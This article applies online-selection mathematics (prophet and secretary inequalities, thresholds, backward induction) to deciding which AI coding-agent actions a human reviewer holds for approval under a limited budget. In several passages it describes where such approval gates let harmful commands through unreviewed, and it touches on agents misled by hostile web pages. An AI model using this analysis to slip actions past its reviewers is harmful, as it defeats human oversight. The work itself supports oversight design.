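# Choosing which automated decisions a human reviews, under a limited budget and in real time

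## The problem: many automated actions, few human reviews

Online selection is the problem of choosing items from a sequence when the chooser must take or pass each item before seeing the later ones. Mathematicians have studied it since the 1960s, usually with job applicants or auctions as the example. It also arises in supervising automated systems. Software can propose hundreds of actions in a day, but people can check only a few, and many actions cannot wait until the end of the day for someone to compare them all.

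A coding agent, for example, uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and some commands do damage that nobody can undo. The usual safeguard, described in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), is an approval gate, which pauses the agent before a risky action until a person approves or rejects it. Suppose the agent proposes ten risky commands in a day, and the developer has time to read only two carefully. The first command would delete a folder that is probably temporary. The gate has to pause it for review or let it run before the other nine commands arrive.

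Asking a human to approve every action can make the reviews less careful. Until recently, the coding agent Claude Code did this by default. Its maker, Anthropic, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of the permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support a change in its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. Still, the figures fit the complaint in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who click "approve" all day stop reading. Turan concludes that a guard that sends five hundred actions a day to its reviewer can be less safe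 than one that sends five, because the routine approvals use up the attention that the dangerous action needs. Turan bases this on a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, not a study of people.

Since August 2026, an automated classifier has handled most of these approvals in Claude Code. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A person therefore still has a few actions to review, and there must be a way to choose them.

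### The stream, the budget and the benchmark

A stream consists of n actions that arrive one after another. Each has a value, written v₁, v₂ and so on: the expected harm that a review of the action would avert, net of the cost of the review. Estimating that number is hard, but for the moment assume that it appears, correct, together with the action. The review budget, ℓ, is the number of actions that a human can actually review in the period. To hold an action is to pause it for review; to let it through is to allow it to run unreviewed. The total number of holds is k. When choices are final, k equals ℓ, since every hold uses up a review. (If a held action may go free again to make room for a better one, k can be larger.)

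A day with ten actions and two reviews serves as the running example. The values, in order of arrival, are

3, 1, 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 8, 2, 6.

Someone who saw the whole day in advance would review the actions worth 9 and 8, for a total of 17. A gate that holds the first two actions gets 3 + 1 = 4. A gate can instead follow a threshold rule, which holds every action worth at least a set value until the budget runs out. A threshold of 3 gets 3 + 7 = 10 and leaves no review for the 9. A threshold of 8 gets the full 17 and a threshold of 10 gets nothing, but the best threshold is clear only after the day ends.

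The literature calls the person with foresight a prophet. The prophet benchmark is the expected total of the ℓ highest values in the stream, in symbols

OPT = E[ the largest sum of at most ℓ of the values v₁, …, vₙ ].

A rule's competitive ratio is the share of OPT that it achieves in expectation in the worst case the model permits. A rule with ratio 1/2 averts, on average, at least half as much harm as the prophet would, whatever the distributions of the values. The 10 out of 17 above is the result for one day and one order, so it is not a competitive ratio, and a rule with a good ratio can still do badly on a given day.

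The ratio also measures harm averted rather than remaining harm, the expected harm from actions let through unreviewed. Suppose every review in the example costs nothing and averts all of the action's harm. The ten actions then carry 43 units of harm in total. The prophet leaves 26 and the gate with its bar at 3 leaves 33, which is not much worse. But on a day when two actions carry nearly all the harm, the prophet leaves almost nothing, while a rule that averts exactly half as much leaves about half of the day's harm. An organization concerned with remaining harm should therefore not assume that a guarantee of one half keeps it close to the prophet's level.

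This difficulty does not arise when all ten actions are available at once. The reviewer can then sort them by value and take the top two, which meets the benchmark exactly. Much research on reviewing AI outputs studies batches like this. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), for example, ranks a set of language-model outputs and compares rankings at budgets such as 20% of the set. The result in a batch depends only on the quality of the scores, but in a stream even a gate with perfect scores loses some value, because it cannot compare an action with those that have not yet arrived.

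An operator could turn the stream into a batch by holding every action until the end of the day, but the agent would then sit idle. Some waiting is possible in practice. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two paused coding agents whose questions wait for the same person, who can choose which to answer first. The pure online problem is the opposite extreme, where the agent moves on as soon as the gate decides.

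### What the chooser may assume

Without some assumption about the values or their order, no rule has a useful guarantee. Suppose only one action can be reviewed, and each action is worth a thousand times the one before until some unknown point, after which every value is zero. Streams with different stopping points look identical while the growth lasts. If there are n possible stopping points, then for at least one of them the chance of holding the most valuable action for review is at most 1/n, and holding an action at random does about as well. Ezra, Feldman and Nehama (2018) describe the two standard ways around this problem in *Prophets and Secretaries with Overbooking*.

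In the prophet model, the values are independent draws from distributions that the chooser knows. The distributions may differ from action to action, and the chooser has no control over the order. For a coding agent, this assumes that the operator knows from past records how much harm a file edit, a package installation or a database change tends to do, and how often. The most dangerous kind of action may come last every day. The independence assumption is the model's weak point, because a whole run of commands can go wrong together if the agent has misunderstood its instructions or read a web page containing hostile ones.

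The secretary model, named after a puzzle about hiring, assumes nothing about the values, which an adversary may choose, but it does assume that every order of arrival is equally likely. It might appeal to an operator who has a new agent and no record of its mistakes. But random order looks doubtful for a single agent, which reads, then writes, then tests, then deploys, so the commands that touch production systems tend to come at the end. A stream that mixes the actions of many unrelated users is closer to random order.

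The classical prophet and secretary theorems are about numbers, so applying them to reviewers is an analogy, and its usefulness depends on how well these assumptions hold.

### One threshold secures half

Suppose the developer can review only one action (ℓ = 1), so OPT is the expected highest value. In the prophet model, a single threshold fixed in advance guarantees at least half of OPT, and no rule can guarantee more. *Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to two papers by Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston from 1977 and 1978. They had shown only that the best factor lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and they credited D. J. H. Garling with the exact value of 1/2. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a single threshold is enough to achieve this factor.

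In the proof, the chooser sets a threshold τ and holds the first action whose value reaches it. The probability that at least one action in the stream reaches τ is q. The chooser's reward from a held action is τ plus the amount by which the action's value exceeds τ.

The base is easy: the chooser collects it with probability q, so it contributes τq.

For the excess, consider action i. It contributes the amount by which vᵢ exceeds τ, provided that no earlier action has taken the review. The review is still free when action i arrives with probability at least 1 − q, since 1 − q is the probability that it is still free at the end of the day. Because the values are independent, this probability has nothing to do with vᵢ. The expected excess is therefore at least 1 − q times the sum, over all actions, of their expected excesses above τ. And that sum is at least OPT − τ, because the highest value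 alone cannot exceed τ by more than all the excesses together. So

expected reward ≥ τq + (1 − q)(OPT − τ).

If τ = OPT/2, then τ and OPT − τ both equal OPT/2, so q cancels and the right-hand side is OPT/2. Setting τ to the median of the highest value also works, because then q = 1/2 (ties need some care) and the τ terms cancel.

Suppose the highest value in the example stream averages 9 on days of this kind, so the threshold is 4.5. With only one review available, the gate holds the third action, which has a value of 7, for review and lets an action with a value of 9 through two steps later.

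The rule appeals to an operator because it needs only one number, the mean or the median of the day's highest value. The operator doesn't need to know the order of the actions or their separate distributions. Correa and colleagues point out that the threshold stays valid when the order is unknown.

It is natural to suspect that a cleverer rule would beat one half. A stream of two actions shows that none can. The first action is worth 1 for certain. The second is worth 1/ε with probability ε, and otherwise nothing. A chooser who holds the first action gets 1. One who waits gets ε × 1/ε, which is also 1, and mixing the two at random changes nothing. The prophet takes the second action when it is worth something and the first when it is not, and expects

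ε × 1/ε + (1 − ε) × 1 = 2 − ε.

With ε = 0.01, the second action is worth 100 one day in a hundred, and the chooser gets 1 on average while the prophet gets 1.99. As ε shrinks, the ratio 1/(2 − ε) approaches 1/2. The example is artificial, but it resembles a familiar situation in which a moderately risky command arrives in the morning and there is a very small chance of a disaster in the afternoon. The loss comes from missing information, so better calculations at the gate cannot recover it.

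Half the prophet's expected reward is the guarantee for the worst stream, and the chooser can do better on some others. A chooser who knows the distributions and the order can find the best rule for a given stream by working backwards. If the chooser reaches the last action, they hold it whatever its value. They hold an earlier action only if it is worth more than the expected reward from carrying on. Suppose there are two actions, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. Carrying on after the first is worth 1.5 on average, so the chooser holds the first only if it is worth 2. This gives an expected reward of 1.75, the same as the prophet's.

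Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, apply the same reasoning to people who supervise an algorithm, and theirs is the published model closest to a review budget. A caseworker follows a default recommendation but may override it K times in T periods. In each period, the caseworker sees how much an override would gain and decides whether to use one or save it. The best policy is to override when the gain is at least as large as the expected future loss from having one fewer override. This threshold changes with the time and the overrides left. With two periods and one override, it is the expected gain in the last period, just as in the two-action example. Pokharel and colleagues relate their model to prophet and secretary problems, but they study how fast people use up the budget and prove no competitive ratio. Their caseworker also knows the gain before using an override,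 whereas a reviewer usually finds out what a command would have done by reviewing it.

### Watching first, then choosing

If the chooser knows only that the actions arrive in random order, and nothing about their values, it has to use the early actions as the standard for judging later ones. *Prophet Secretary* (Esfandiari, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2015) credits Eugene Dynkin with finding the optimal rule in 1963. The chooser lets the first r actions through regardless of their value, then holds for review the next action worth more than any of them.

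To see how large r should be, compute the chance that the rule catches the highest value of the day. That value is equally likely to be at any position j. If j is r or earlier, the rule has already let it through. If j is later, the rule catches it exactly when the best of the j − 1 actions before it fell among the first r, since otherwise some earlier action would have taken the review. This has probability r/(j − 1). Adding up the positions gives

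P(success) = (r/n) × [ 1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/(n−1) ].

For a long stream, let x be the share r/n of actions let through at the start. The expression approaches −x ln x, which is largest at x = 1/e, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.368. So the gate should observe but let through roughly the first 37% of the stream, and it then catches the most valuable action about 37% of the time. A rule that catches the top value with probability 1/e gets at least 1/e of that value in expectation. No rule can guarantee a larger share, because the adversary can make one action so valuable that all the others are negligible by comparison.

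For ten actions the best r is 3, and the chance of success is about 0.40. On the running stream with one review, the gate lets through 3, 1 and 7, sets its threshold at 7, lets the 2 pass, and holds the 9. It catches the 9 only because the order is lucky. In three out of ten random orders, the 9 is among the first three actions, so no later action can exceed the threshold and the review goes unused. In some other orders, the gate holds the 8 before the 9 arrives. This counts as a failure to pick the best action, but the loss in harm averted is small.

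The rule has another drawback when the actions are dangerous. It lets more than a third of a long stream through unreviewed, however alarming those actions look, solely to establish what counts as alarming that day.

More favorable assumptions bring the chooser closer to the prophet. If all the values come from one known distribution, Correa and colleagues give a rule with a ratio of about 0.745. If the distributions differ but the order is random, which combines the two models, Esfandiari and colleagues reach 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, with thresholds that fall over the day, and prove that no rule exceeds 0.75. But a chooser who does not know the distribution can secure no more than 1/e, even when every value comes from the same one, because what the chooser learns during the stream comes too late to improve on Dynkin's rule (*Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations*, 2026). Old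 records can make up much of the difference. Wang (2018), in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally*, recovers the full 1/2 from a single past value for each position in the stream.

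## What a review is worth

The rules above assume that the value of each review is known, but an operator has to estimate it. Using the chance that an action is wrong as the estimate can lead the reviewer to check one action when another would be more valuable to review.

### The parts of the value

A review averts harm only if the action is wrong and the reviewer both notices the error and can correct it. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices and corrects an error when there is one, H the harm the error would do, and c the cost of the review. Then

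v = p × d × H − c.

Harm and cost have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of work.

Suppose a coding agent proposes two actions and the developer has time to review one. The first rewrites a tangled configuration file. It has a 40% chance of being wrong, the developer would catch half of the errors, and an error would cost 10 hours of work. The second changes a customer database. It has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but the developer would catch 90% of the errors, and an error would cost 200 hours. If both reviews take equally long, c does not affect the comparison. The reviews avert

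file: 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 hours
database: 0.05 × 0.9 × 200 = 9 hours.

The database change is the better one to review, although the file is eight times as likely to be wrong. The expected harm is 4 hours from the file and 10 from the database change, or 14 in total. Reviewing the database change cuts that total to 5 hours, while reviewing the file cuts it only to 12.

The result depends heavily on d. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the developer did no better on the database change, reviewing it would avert 0.05 × 0.136 × 200 = 1.36 hours, less than reviewing the file would. Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable guide to d. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking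 for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

The cost c determines whether a review is worth doing at all. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, works this out for software that reads amounts and dates from financial documents. If an item is correct with probability q, accepting it unreviewed has an expected loss of (1 − q)H. Reviewing it costs c and leaves an error with probability r, so the expected loss is c + rH. Review is better exactly when

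q < 1 − r − c/H.

With c = 1 and r = 0.05, an item that is 90% likely to be correct needs a review if an error would cost 200, because the threshold is then 0.945. If an error would cost 10, the threshold drops to 0.85 and the item can go through without review. A single confidence threshold for all items is therefore wrong in general. Lonkar's argument is theoretical and comes with no data. It also assumes the reviewer has time to spare. Under a tight budget, a review must be worth more than the one it displaces, not just have a positive value.

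Lonkar's r includes errors that the reviewer introduces, but the simpler formula for v ignores them. Blocking a harmless command does some damage, so where false alarms are common, the operator should subtract the damage they are expected to do. Review by a machine can also introduce errors. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had a small language model answer 1,308 math problems, then replaced each answer with the majority vote of five new attempts. This corrected 120 wrong answers but made 28 correct ones wrong. They conclude that such extra work should go to the answers with the highest expected repair value, which are not always the ones most likely to be wrong.

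The reviewer can also trade d against c by checking more or less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts written by another AI. Looking up one line took 3 minutes, a full check of nine lookups took 27, and each missed error added 10 hours. A full check therefore takes less time on average than no check when more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error. One lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts, and nine caught all of them. At an error rate of 5%, the expected time per draft is 30 minutes with no check, 27 with a full check and about 23 with a single lookup. The AI reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, though people may behave differently.

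Human judgment adds little where the automated system already has the answer. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, made this precise for peer review. They split the assessment of a paper into ten aspects, had a language model rate each one, and asked which ratings a human should replace. In their linear model, the value of a human rating depends on how much the aspect counts toward the final score and how uncertain it remains after the language model's rating. On about 3,400 conference papers, the method predicted final scores about as well as full human review, with 20–30% of the human input. However, they treat the human ratings as the truth, so their result does not show how well the method works when reviewers miss things.

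### Ranking by risk or by review value

*Risk Is Not Review Value*, from September 2026, compares the two ways of ranking. Its formula multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by the answer's "affordance" (how readily the available evidence allows a correction) and its impact, then divides by the reviewer time required, though every review takes the same amount of time in the main test.

The benchmark contains 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them correct. The researchers introduced controlled errors into the other half, such as changing a number or overstating the scope of a finding, and assigned each type of error an affordance and an impact by hand. A changed number has affordance 1.00 and impact 1, while an overstated scope has affordance 0.09 and impact 2.

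The study uses two main metrics, and lower is better for both. The wrong-answer exposure ratio (WAER) is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. Post-repair residual exposure (PRRE) is the share still wrong after the reviews. It counts a reviewed answer as repaired only if the benchmark's data allow a definite correction.

| Share of answers reviewed | WAER, ranked by risk | WAER, ranked by review value | PRRE, ranked by risk | PRRE, ranked by review value |
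|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 96.2% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| 40% | 27.4% | 21.9% | 70.4% | 55.6% |

At a budget of 20%, the two rankings nearly tie on WAER because both are close to the best possible score. The budget allows 144 reviews and there are 360 wrong answers, so even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of them unreviewed. Both rankings use almost every review on a wrong answer, but ranking by risk selects about 43 that count as repairable in the benchmark, while ranking by review value selects about 102.

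Part of this advantage is built into the test, because the type of error determines both the affordance used in the ranking and, largely, whether the answer counts as repairable. When the researchers raised the two hand-set components of affordance by 0.2, the advantage on PRRE disappeared (88.8% against 88.1%). No human reviewed any of the answers in the main test. On a third metric, which weights each unreviewed wrong answer by its impact, ranking by review value did worse, leaving 66.8% of the weighted total unreviewed, against 54.9%. The errors with the greatest impact were also hard to repair, so many of them ranked too low to be reviewed.

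That last result matters for an approval gate because a reviewer can refuse a command without working out the correct one, while a reviewer of a written answer may need to find the right answer. For dangerous commands, d therefore depends mostly on whether the reviewer notices the danger. PRRE gives no credit for refusal, so an operator who copied the benchmark's affordances would give too little priority to severe errors that are easy to stop but hard to fix.

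### When order is enough

When a batch is complete and the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the scores matters. Gulati and Wunder point out that any transformation that preserves the order leaves the selection unchanged. Doubling or squaring all ten values in the running example still ranks the 9 and the 8 highest.

The ranking near the review cutoff matters most. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for a model's math answers: the model's own probability that its answer was correct, and the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For one model, the two scores were statistically indistinguishable on AUROC, the usual measure of a whole ranking. But with only 5% of the answers under review, the probe caught 40.2% of the errors and the model's own probability caught 30.8%. AUROC can miss such a difference because it gives equal weight to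 every possible budget, including budgets too large for any reviewer to handle.

A threshold applied to a stream also requires scores on the right scale. Suppose there is one review and the threshold is 4.5, as in the earlier example, but the scores have drifted to twice the true values. The first action, worth 3, now scores 6 and gets the review. In a batch, the same drift would do no harm because doubling every score doesn't change the ranking.

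The scale need not be in true units of harm, however. The threshold that secures half of OPT requires only the median of the highest value, as *Distributional Analysis* (2020) also notes. If an operator takes this median from past scores, and the same system scores today's stream, any distortion that preserves the order shifts the scores and the threshold together. The gate then makes the same decisions as it would with the true values. An update to the scoring model can make the old threshold invalid, even if the new model ranks actions better.

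Other rules need more, such as working backwards from the last action, which requires averages. A distortion of the scores can change those even when it preserves the order. Suppose the current action is worth 3 and the next is worth 0 or 5 with equal probability. Waiting is worth 2.5 on average, so the gate should hold the current action. If the scores are the squares of the values, the comparison becomes 9 against 12.5, and the gate waits. Dynkin's rule, for actions that arrive in random order, needs no scale because it only compares each action with earlier ones.

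### The cost of wrong scores

Scores can also be wrong by different amounts for different actions, which changes their order as well. If the errors stay within a known percentage, a short calculation bounds the damage. Suppose every value is at least zero and every score sᵢ satisfies

(1 − δ)vᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ (1 + δ)vᵢ.

Suppose also that a rule has competitive ratio ρ on the stream of scores. The argument takes three steps.

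1. Take the actions that a prophet with the true values would choose. Their scores add up to at least (1 − δ) times their true value, so the best expected total of the scores is at least (1 − δ)OPT.
2. The rule secures a share ρ of that total, so the scores of the actions it holds add up to at least ρ(1 − δ)OPT in expectation.
3. Each held action is truly worth at least its score divided by 1 + δ.

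The true expected reward is therefore at least

ρ × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) × OPT.

With δ = 0.2, the fraction is 0.8/1.2, so two thirds of ρ remains. A rule that guarantees one half with perfect scores still guarantees one third. The fraction cannot be improved in general, even in a batch. If two actions both score 12, one may be worth 10 and the other 15, and a gate that picks the one worth 10 gets two thirds of the best result.

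A 20% error is optimistic for a product of several estimates. If p, d and H can each be off by 20%, their product can be anywhere from 0.512 to 1.728 times its true value, and the guarantee shrinks to about 30% of ρ. Subtracting the cost makes the relative error larger still. A review that averts 3 hours of harm at a cost of 2 hours has a value of 1 hour, but a 20% error in the harm averted puts the estimate anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 hours. The bound also doesn't apply when the scoring system gives a dangerous action a score of zero, because an error below 100% can't reduce a positive value to zero.

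The second step needs a guarantee that holds for the scores themselves, with a threshold set from their distribution. The operator may also be wrong about that distribution. *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (2025) studies values that all come from one distribution, where knowing the distribution exactly allows a ratio of about 0.745. The chooser's version of the distribution can be nearly useless if it is wrong by a probability of order 1/n. Even that small an error leaves a substantial chance, over n actions, that at least one value comes from the part the chooser has missed. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, the missed part could be a kind of disaster that happens once in a thousand actions, never appeared in the records, and can outweigh the rest of the day's values.

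Random noise is less damaging when the chooser can learn to correct for it. *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* gives a rule for a chooser who sees a noisy reward and some context for each item. The rule decides when to stop by using the lower end of the range in which an item's true value probably lies. When all the values come from one distribution, the rule reaches a ratio of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. When the distributions differ, the paper obtains 1/2 only under additional conditions. An operator who wants to learn scores in this way needs feedback on past actions, but human review provides feedback only on the actions that someone reviewed.

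### Timing reviews within a task

The benchmark OPT adds up the values of separate reviews. That makes sense for unrelated actions, but not always within one task. Suppose an agent has misread its instructions and so proposes two bad commands. Reviewing either would reveal the misunderstanding and avert 6 hours of harm. Reviewing both averts little more than 6 hours, although the two values add up to 12.

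*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes several ways long tasks go wrong. More steps give more opportunities for error, but this alone doesn't make one error lead to another. In "contamination", the agent keeps a faulty result and builds on it. When that can happen, reviewing an early step is worth more than the harm that step would do by itself, because the review also protects the later steps.

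Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to place checks in a multi-step task. In their model, once one step is wrong, all later steps are wrong too. At a check, the user confirms the current state or goes back to the last confirmed step, looks for the first error and has the agent redo the work from there. The method works backwards from the end of the task to pick the checks that minimize the expected time. In one example, the five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, so the whole task succeeds about 32% of the time. After confirming step 1, the user should check again after steps 2 and 3, then wait until step 5. In a test with 48 people supervising simulated agents, the method cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred it.

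In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (July 2026), Luo and Ding fix the number of reviews and ask how far apart they should be. The agent's expected error at each stage grows with the number of stages since the last review. If review costs are negligible, the gaps between reviews should differ by at most one stage, because a gap's total error grows faster than its length. For example, if the error grows by one unit per stage, a gap of three stages adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units. Two such gaps add 12, while a gap of two and a gap of four add 3 + 10 = 13.

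A later review usually takes longer because there is more work to read. Luo and Ding prove that if review time increases with the length of the work, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the task goes on. If review time increases steeply enough, all the reviews should happen in the first few stages.

When error and cost both grow linearly, there is an exact procedure for placing the reviews. It starts with one stage before each review and none after the last, then adds the remaining stages one at a time, each where it increases the total loss least. For ten stages and three reviews, with effective reviews and a moderate reading cost, the procedure puts the reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. Without the reading cost, it gives gaps of three, three and four stages.

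The experiments support this only in part. Language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. In the first experiment, the agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers. Sections reviewed after stages 1, 4 and 9 scored 5.06 out of 10 for quality, and those reviewed after stages 7, 8 and 9 scored 5.05, a difference well within the margin of error. The first schedule gave the reviewer much less to read, 1,122 tokens (word fragments) against 1,797. In the second experiment, with ten web pages, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 led to the highest score, 7.74. Evenly spaced reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 led to a score of 7.56, and the 1, 4, 9 schedule to 7.04. Without any review, the scores in the two experiments were 3.93 and 4.36, so having some review mattered more than its exact timing.

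In both models, a review is assumed to be able to repair earlier work. That assumption is reasonable for a draft or a web page. But if an agent deletes a database at stage 3, a review at stage 4 can reveal the loss but not reverse it. The gate has to hold that command for review before it runs, whatever the review schedule for the rest of the task.

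## Spending the budget when every choice is final

A command runs as soon as the gate lets it through, and the time a developer spends reviewing a held command can't be recovered, even if the command was harmless. If the gate can't reverse either choice, k = ℓ. At each action, the gate must then decide whether to use a review now or save it for later in the day.

### Working backwards from the last action

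An operator who knows the distributions can make this comparison exactly. Suppose the operator can review one of three actions, whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the review is still free at the third action, the gate holds that action whatever its value and gets 0.5 on average. At the second action, the gate should therefore hold only a value above 0.5. Half the time the value is above 0.5 and averages 0.75, and otherwise the gate waits and expects 0.5. Arriving at the second action with the review still free is thus worth

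0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

This is the threshold for the first action. The first value exceeds it with probability 0.375 and then averages 0.8125, so the whole rule earns

0.375 × 0.8125 + 0.625 × 0.625 ≈ 0.695.

The thresholds are 0.625, 0.5 and 0. The prophet gets the highest of the three values, which averages 0.75. The rule gets about 93% of OPT on this stream, compared with 50% in the worst case.

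With several reviews, the calculation has to keep track of how many are left. Let V(t, j) be the expected total from the best rule when t actions are still to come and j reviews remain. Nothing comes from a stream without actions or a budget without reviews, so V(0, j) = V(t, 0) = 0. For the rest,

V(t, j) = E[ max( v + V(t−1, j−1), V(t−1, j) ) ],

where v is the value of the next action. The gate should hold that action when

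v ≥ V(t−1, j) − V(t−1, j−1).

The right-hand side is the expected value of saving the review for later. *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (Kong and Murthy, 2026) starts from this recursion for values that share one distribution. The recursion also works when the distributions differ, as long as the operator knows the order in which they come. For 1,000 actions and 25 reviews, a computer needs to calculate about 25,000 numbers, which it can do before the day begins.

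In the running example, ten actions compete for two reviews. Suppose the operator knows that values on such days spread evenly between 0 and 10. Working backwards gives these thresholds for the first eight actions:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Reviews left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | 7.57 | 7.35 | 7.08 | 6.76 | 6.34 | 7.42 | 6.95 | 6.25 |
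| Held? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The gate holds the 9 and the 8 and matches the prophet's 17, though only because the 7 falls just short of the third threshold. Over many such days the rule averages 16.4, against 17.3 for the prophet. The threshold falls as the day runs out, but jumps after the first hold because only one review is left. The best fixed threshold for these days, about 6.5, averages 15.7, and on this day it holds the 7 and the 9.

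### What a larger budget guarantees

The half that one review secures is a poor guide to larger budgets. With 25 reviews, one bad decision wastes only a small part of the budget, and the number of valuable actions in a day is more predictable in relative terms. Saeed Alaei proved in 2011 that a rule for the prophet model can secure at least

1 − 1/√(ℓ + 3)

of OPT. This is 0.5 for one review, 0.81 for 25 and 0.90 for 100.

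Alaei's rule starts from an easier problem, in which the chooser must keep to the budget only on average. The best plan for that problem is to review every action above a threshold, set so that an average of ℓ actions exceed it each day. This plan's expected total is at least OPT, because the prophet keeps to the budget every day and so also keeps to it on average. On a real day, more than ℓ actions may exceed the threshold, and a gate that held them first come, first served would have no reviews left for the late ones. The rule therefore skips some early candidates at random, so that every action above the threshold has a chance of at least γ of being reviewed. Because that chance does not depend on how far the action exceeds the threshold, the rule's expected total is at least γ times that of the easier problem, and so at least γ × OPT.

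*Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2022) gives a small case that shows why γ has to be below 1. One review is available for two actions, each of which exceeds the threshold with probability 1/2. If the gate always holds the first action when it exceeds the threshold, the review is free for the second only half the time. If the gate instead holds it with probability γ, the review is free for the second with probability 1 − γ/2. This equals γ, the first action's chance of being held once it exceeds the threshold, when γ = 2/3.

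Jiang and colleagues also found the largest possible γ for each budget. The worst streams are long ones in which each action has only a tiny chance of exceeding the threshold. For two reviews the best γ is 0.615, compared with 0.553 from Alaei's formula, and for eight it is 0.789, compared with 0.698. These values are exact when a rule is compared with the easier problem. A rule might do slightly better against the prophet, who is a weaker competitor, but Jiang and colleagues show that with two reviews no rule can guarantee more than 0.627.

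An operator may dislike a gate that lets an alarming command through at random. If the order of the distributions is known, working backwards from the end of the stream gives a rule that needs no randomness. This rule has the highest expected total of any rule on that stream, so any guarantee on the expected total that holds for another rule in this model also holds for it.

The standard guarantee in the secretary model is much weaker. Ezra and colleagues quote it from Robert Kleinberg's 2005 work as 1 − 5/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of reviews. The formula gives zero at 25 reviews and a negative number below that, so it guarantees nothing to a developer with ten. At 100 reviews it gives one half. Guaranteeing 90% takes 2,500 reviews, compared with 97 under Alaei's formula.

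Qiao and Zhang (2025), in *Optimal k-Secretary with Logarithmic Memory*, cite later rules that secure 1/e for every budget, however small, and more than 1/e for budgets of two or more reviews. They also confirm that for large budgets Kleinberg's result can be improved only in the constant, because the loss cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/√ℓ. Their rule matches this limit while storing only about log ℓ items, though saving memory matters more for a network router than for an approval gate. The rule's more useful property here is that, like Dynkin's, it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

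### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to explain and audit, and it secures well over half when there are several reviews. *Static pricing for multi-unit prophet inequalities* (Chawla, Devanur and Lykouris, 2020) proves this by extending the argument for one review. The proof again splits the reward from each held action into the threshold τ and the excess above it. It now depends on μ, the share of the ℓ reviews that the gate uses on average, and δ, the probability that at least one review is left at the end of the day.

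The threshold parts add up to μℓτ on average. Each action's excess counts whenever a review is free, which has probability at least δ, so the excess parts add up to at least δ times the sum of all expected excesses. The prophet holds at most ℓ actions and therefore gets at most ℓτ plus that same sum. It follows that

expected reward ≥ min(μ, δ) × OPT.

A higher threshold uses fewer reviews, so μ falls and δ rises. The guarantee is best where they are equal. With one review, μ is 1 − δ, so both are 1/2. With two reviews, both can be larger because the gate can use one review and still have the other free. In the worst case, the number of actions above the threshold follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. μ and δ are then equal at 0.586, when an average of about 1.42 actions exceed the threshold. The operator should therefore set the threshold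 so that, on average, fewer actions exceed it than there are reviews, to keep some review capacity in reserve.

For one review, half of OPT is a good threshold. Dividing that threshold by the budget gives OPT/(2ℓ), but Chawla and colleagues point out that this guarantees no more than half of OPT, even for large budgets. For example, with a budget of 25 reviews, 25 actions worth 0.5 might arrive before 25 actions worth 1. OPT is 25 and the threshold is 0.5, so the gate spends the whole budget on the first group and gets 12.5.

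If the actions arrive in random order, a fixed threshold does considerably better. Arnosti and Ma (2021), in *Tight Guarantees for Static Threshold Policies in the Prophet Secretary Problem*, study independent values from known distributions in random order and show that the best fixed threshold secures exactly

1 − e^(−ℓ) ℓ^ℓ / ℓ!

of OPT. For large ℓ this is close to 1 − 1/√(2πℓ), which gives 0.92 for 25 reviews and 0.96 for 100. From five reviews upward, the operator can reach this guarantee by choosing the threshold that exactly ℓ actions exceed on average. This requires only a count of past actions above each score, not scores in true units of harm.

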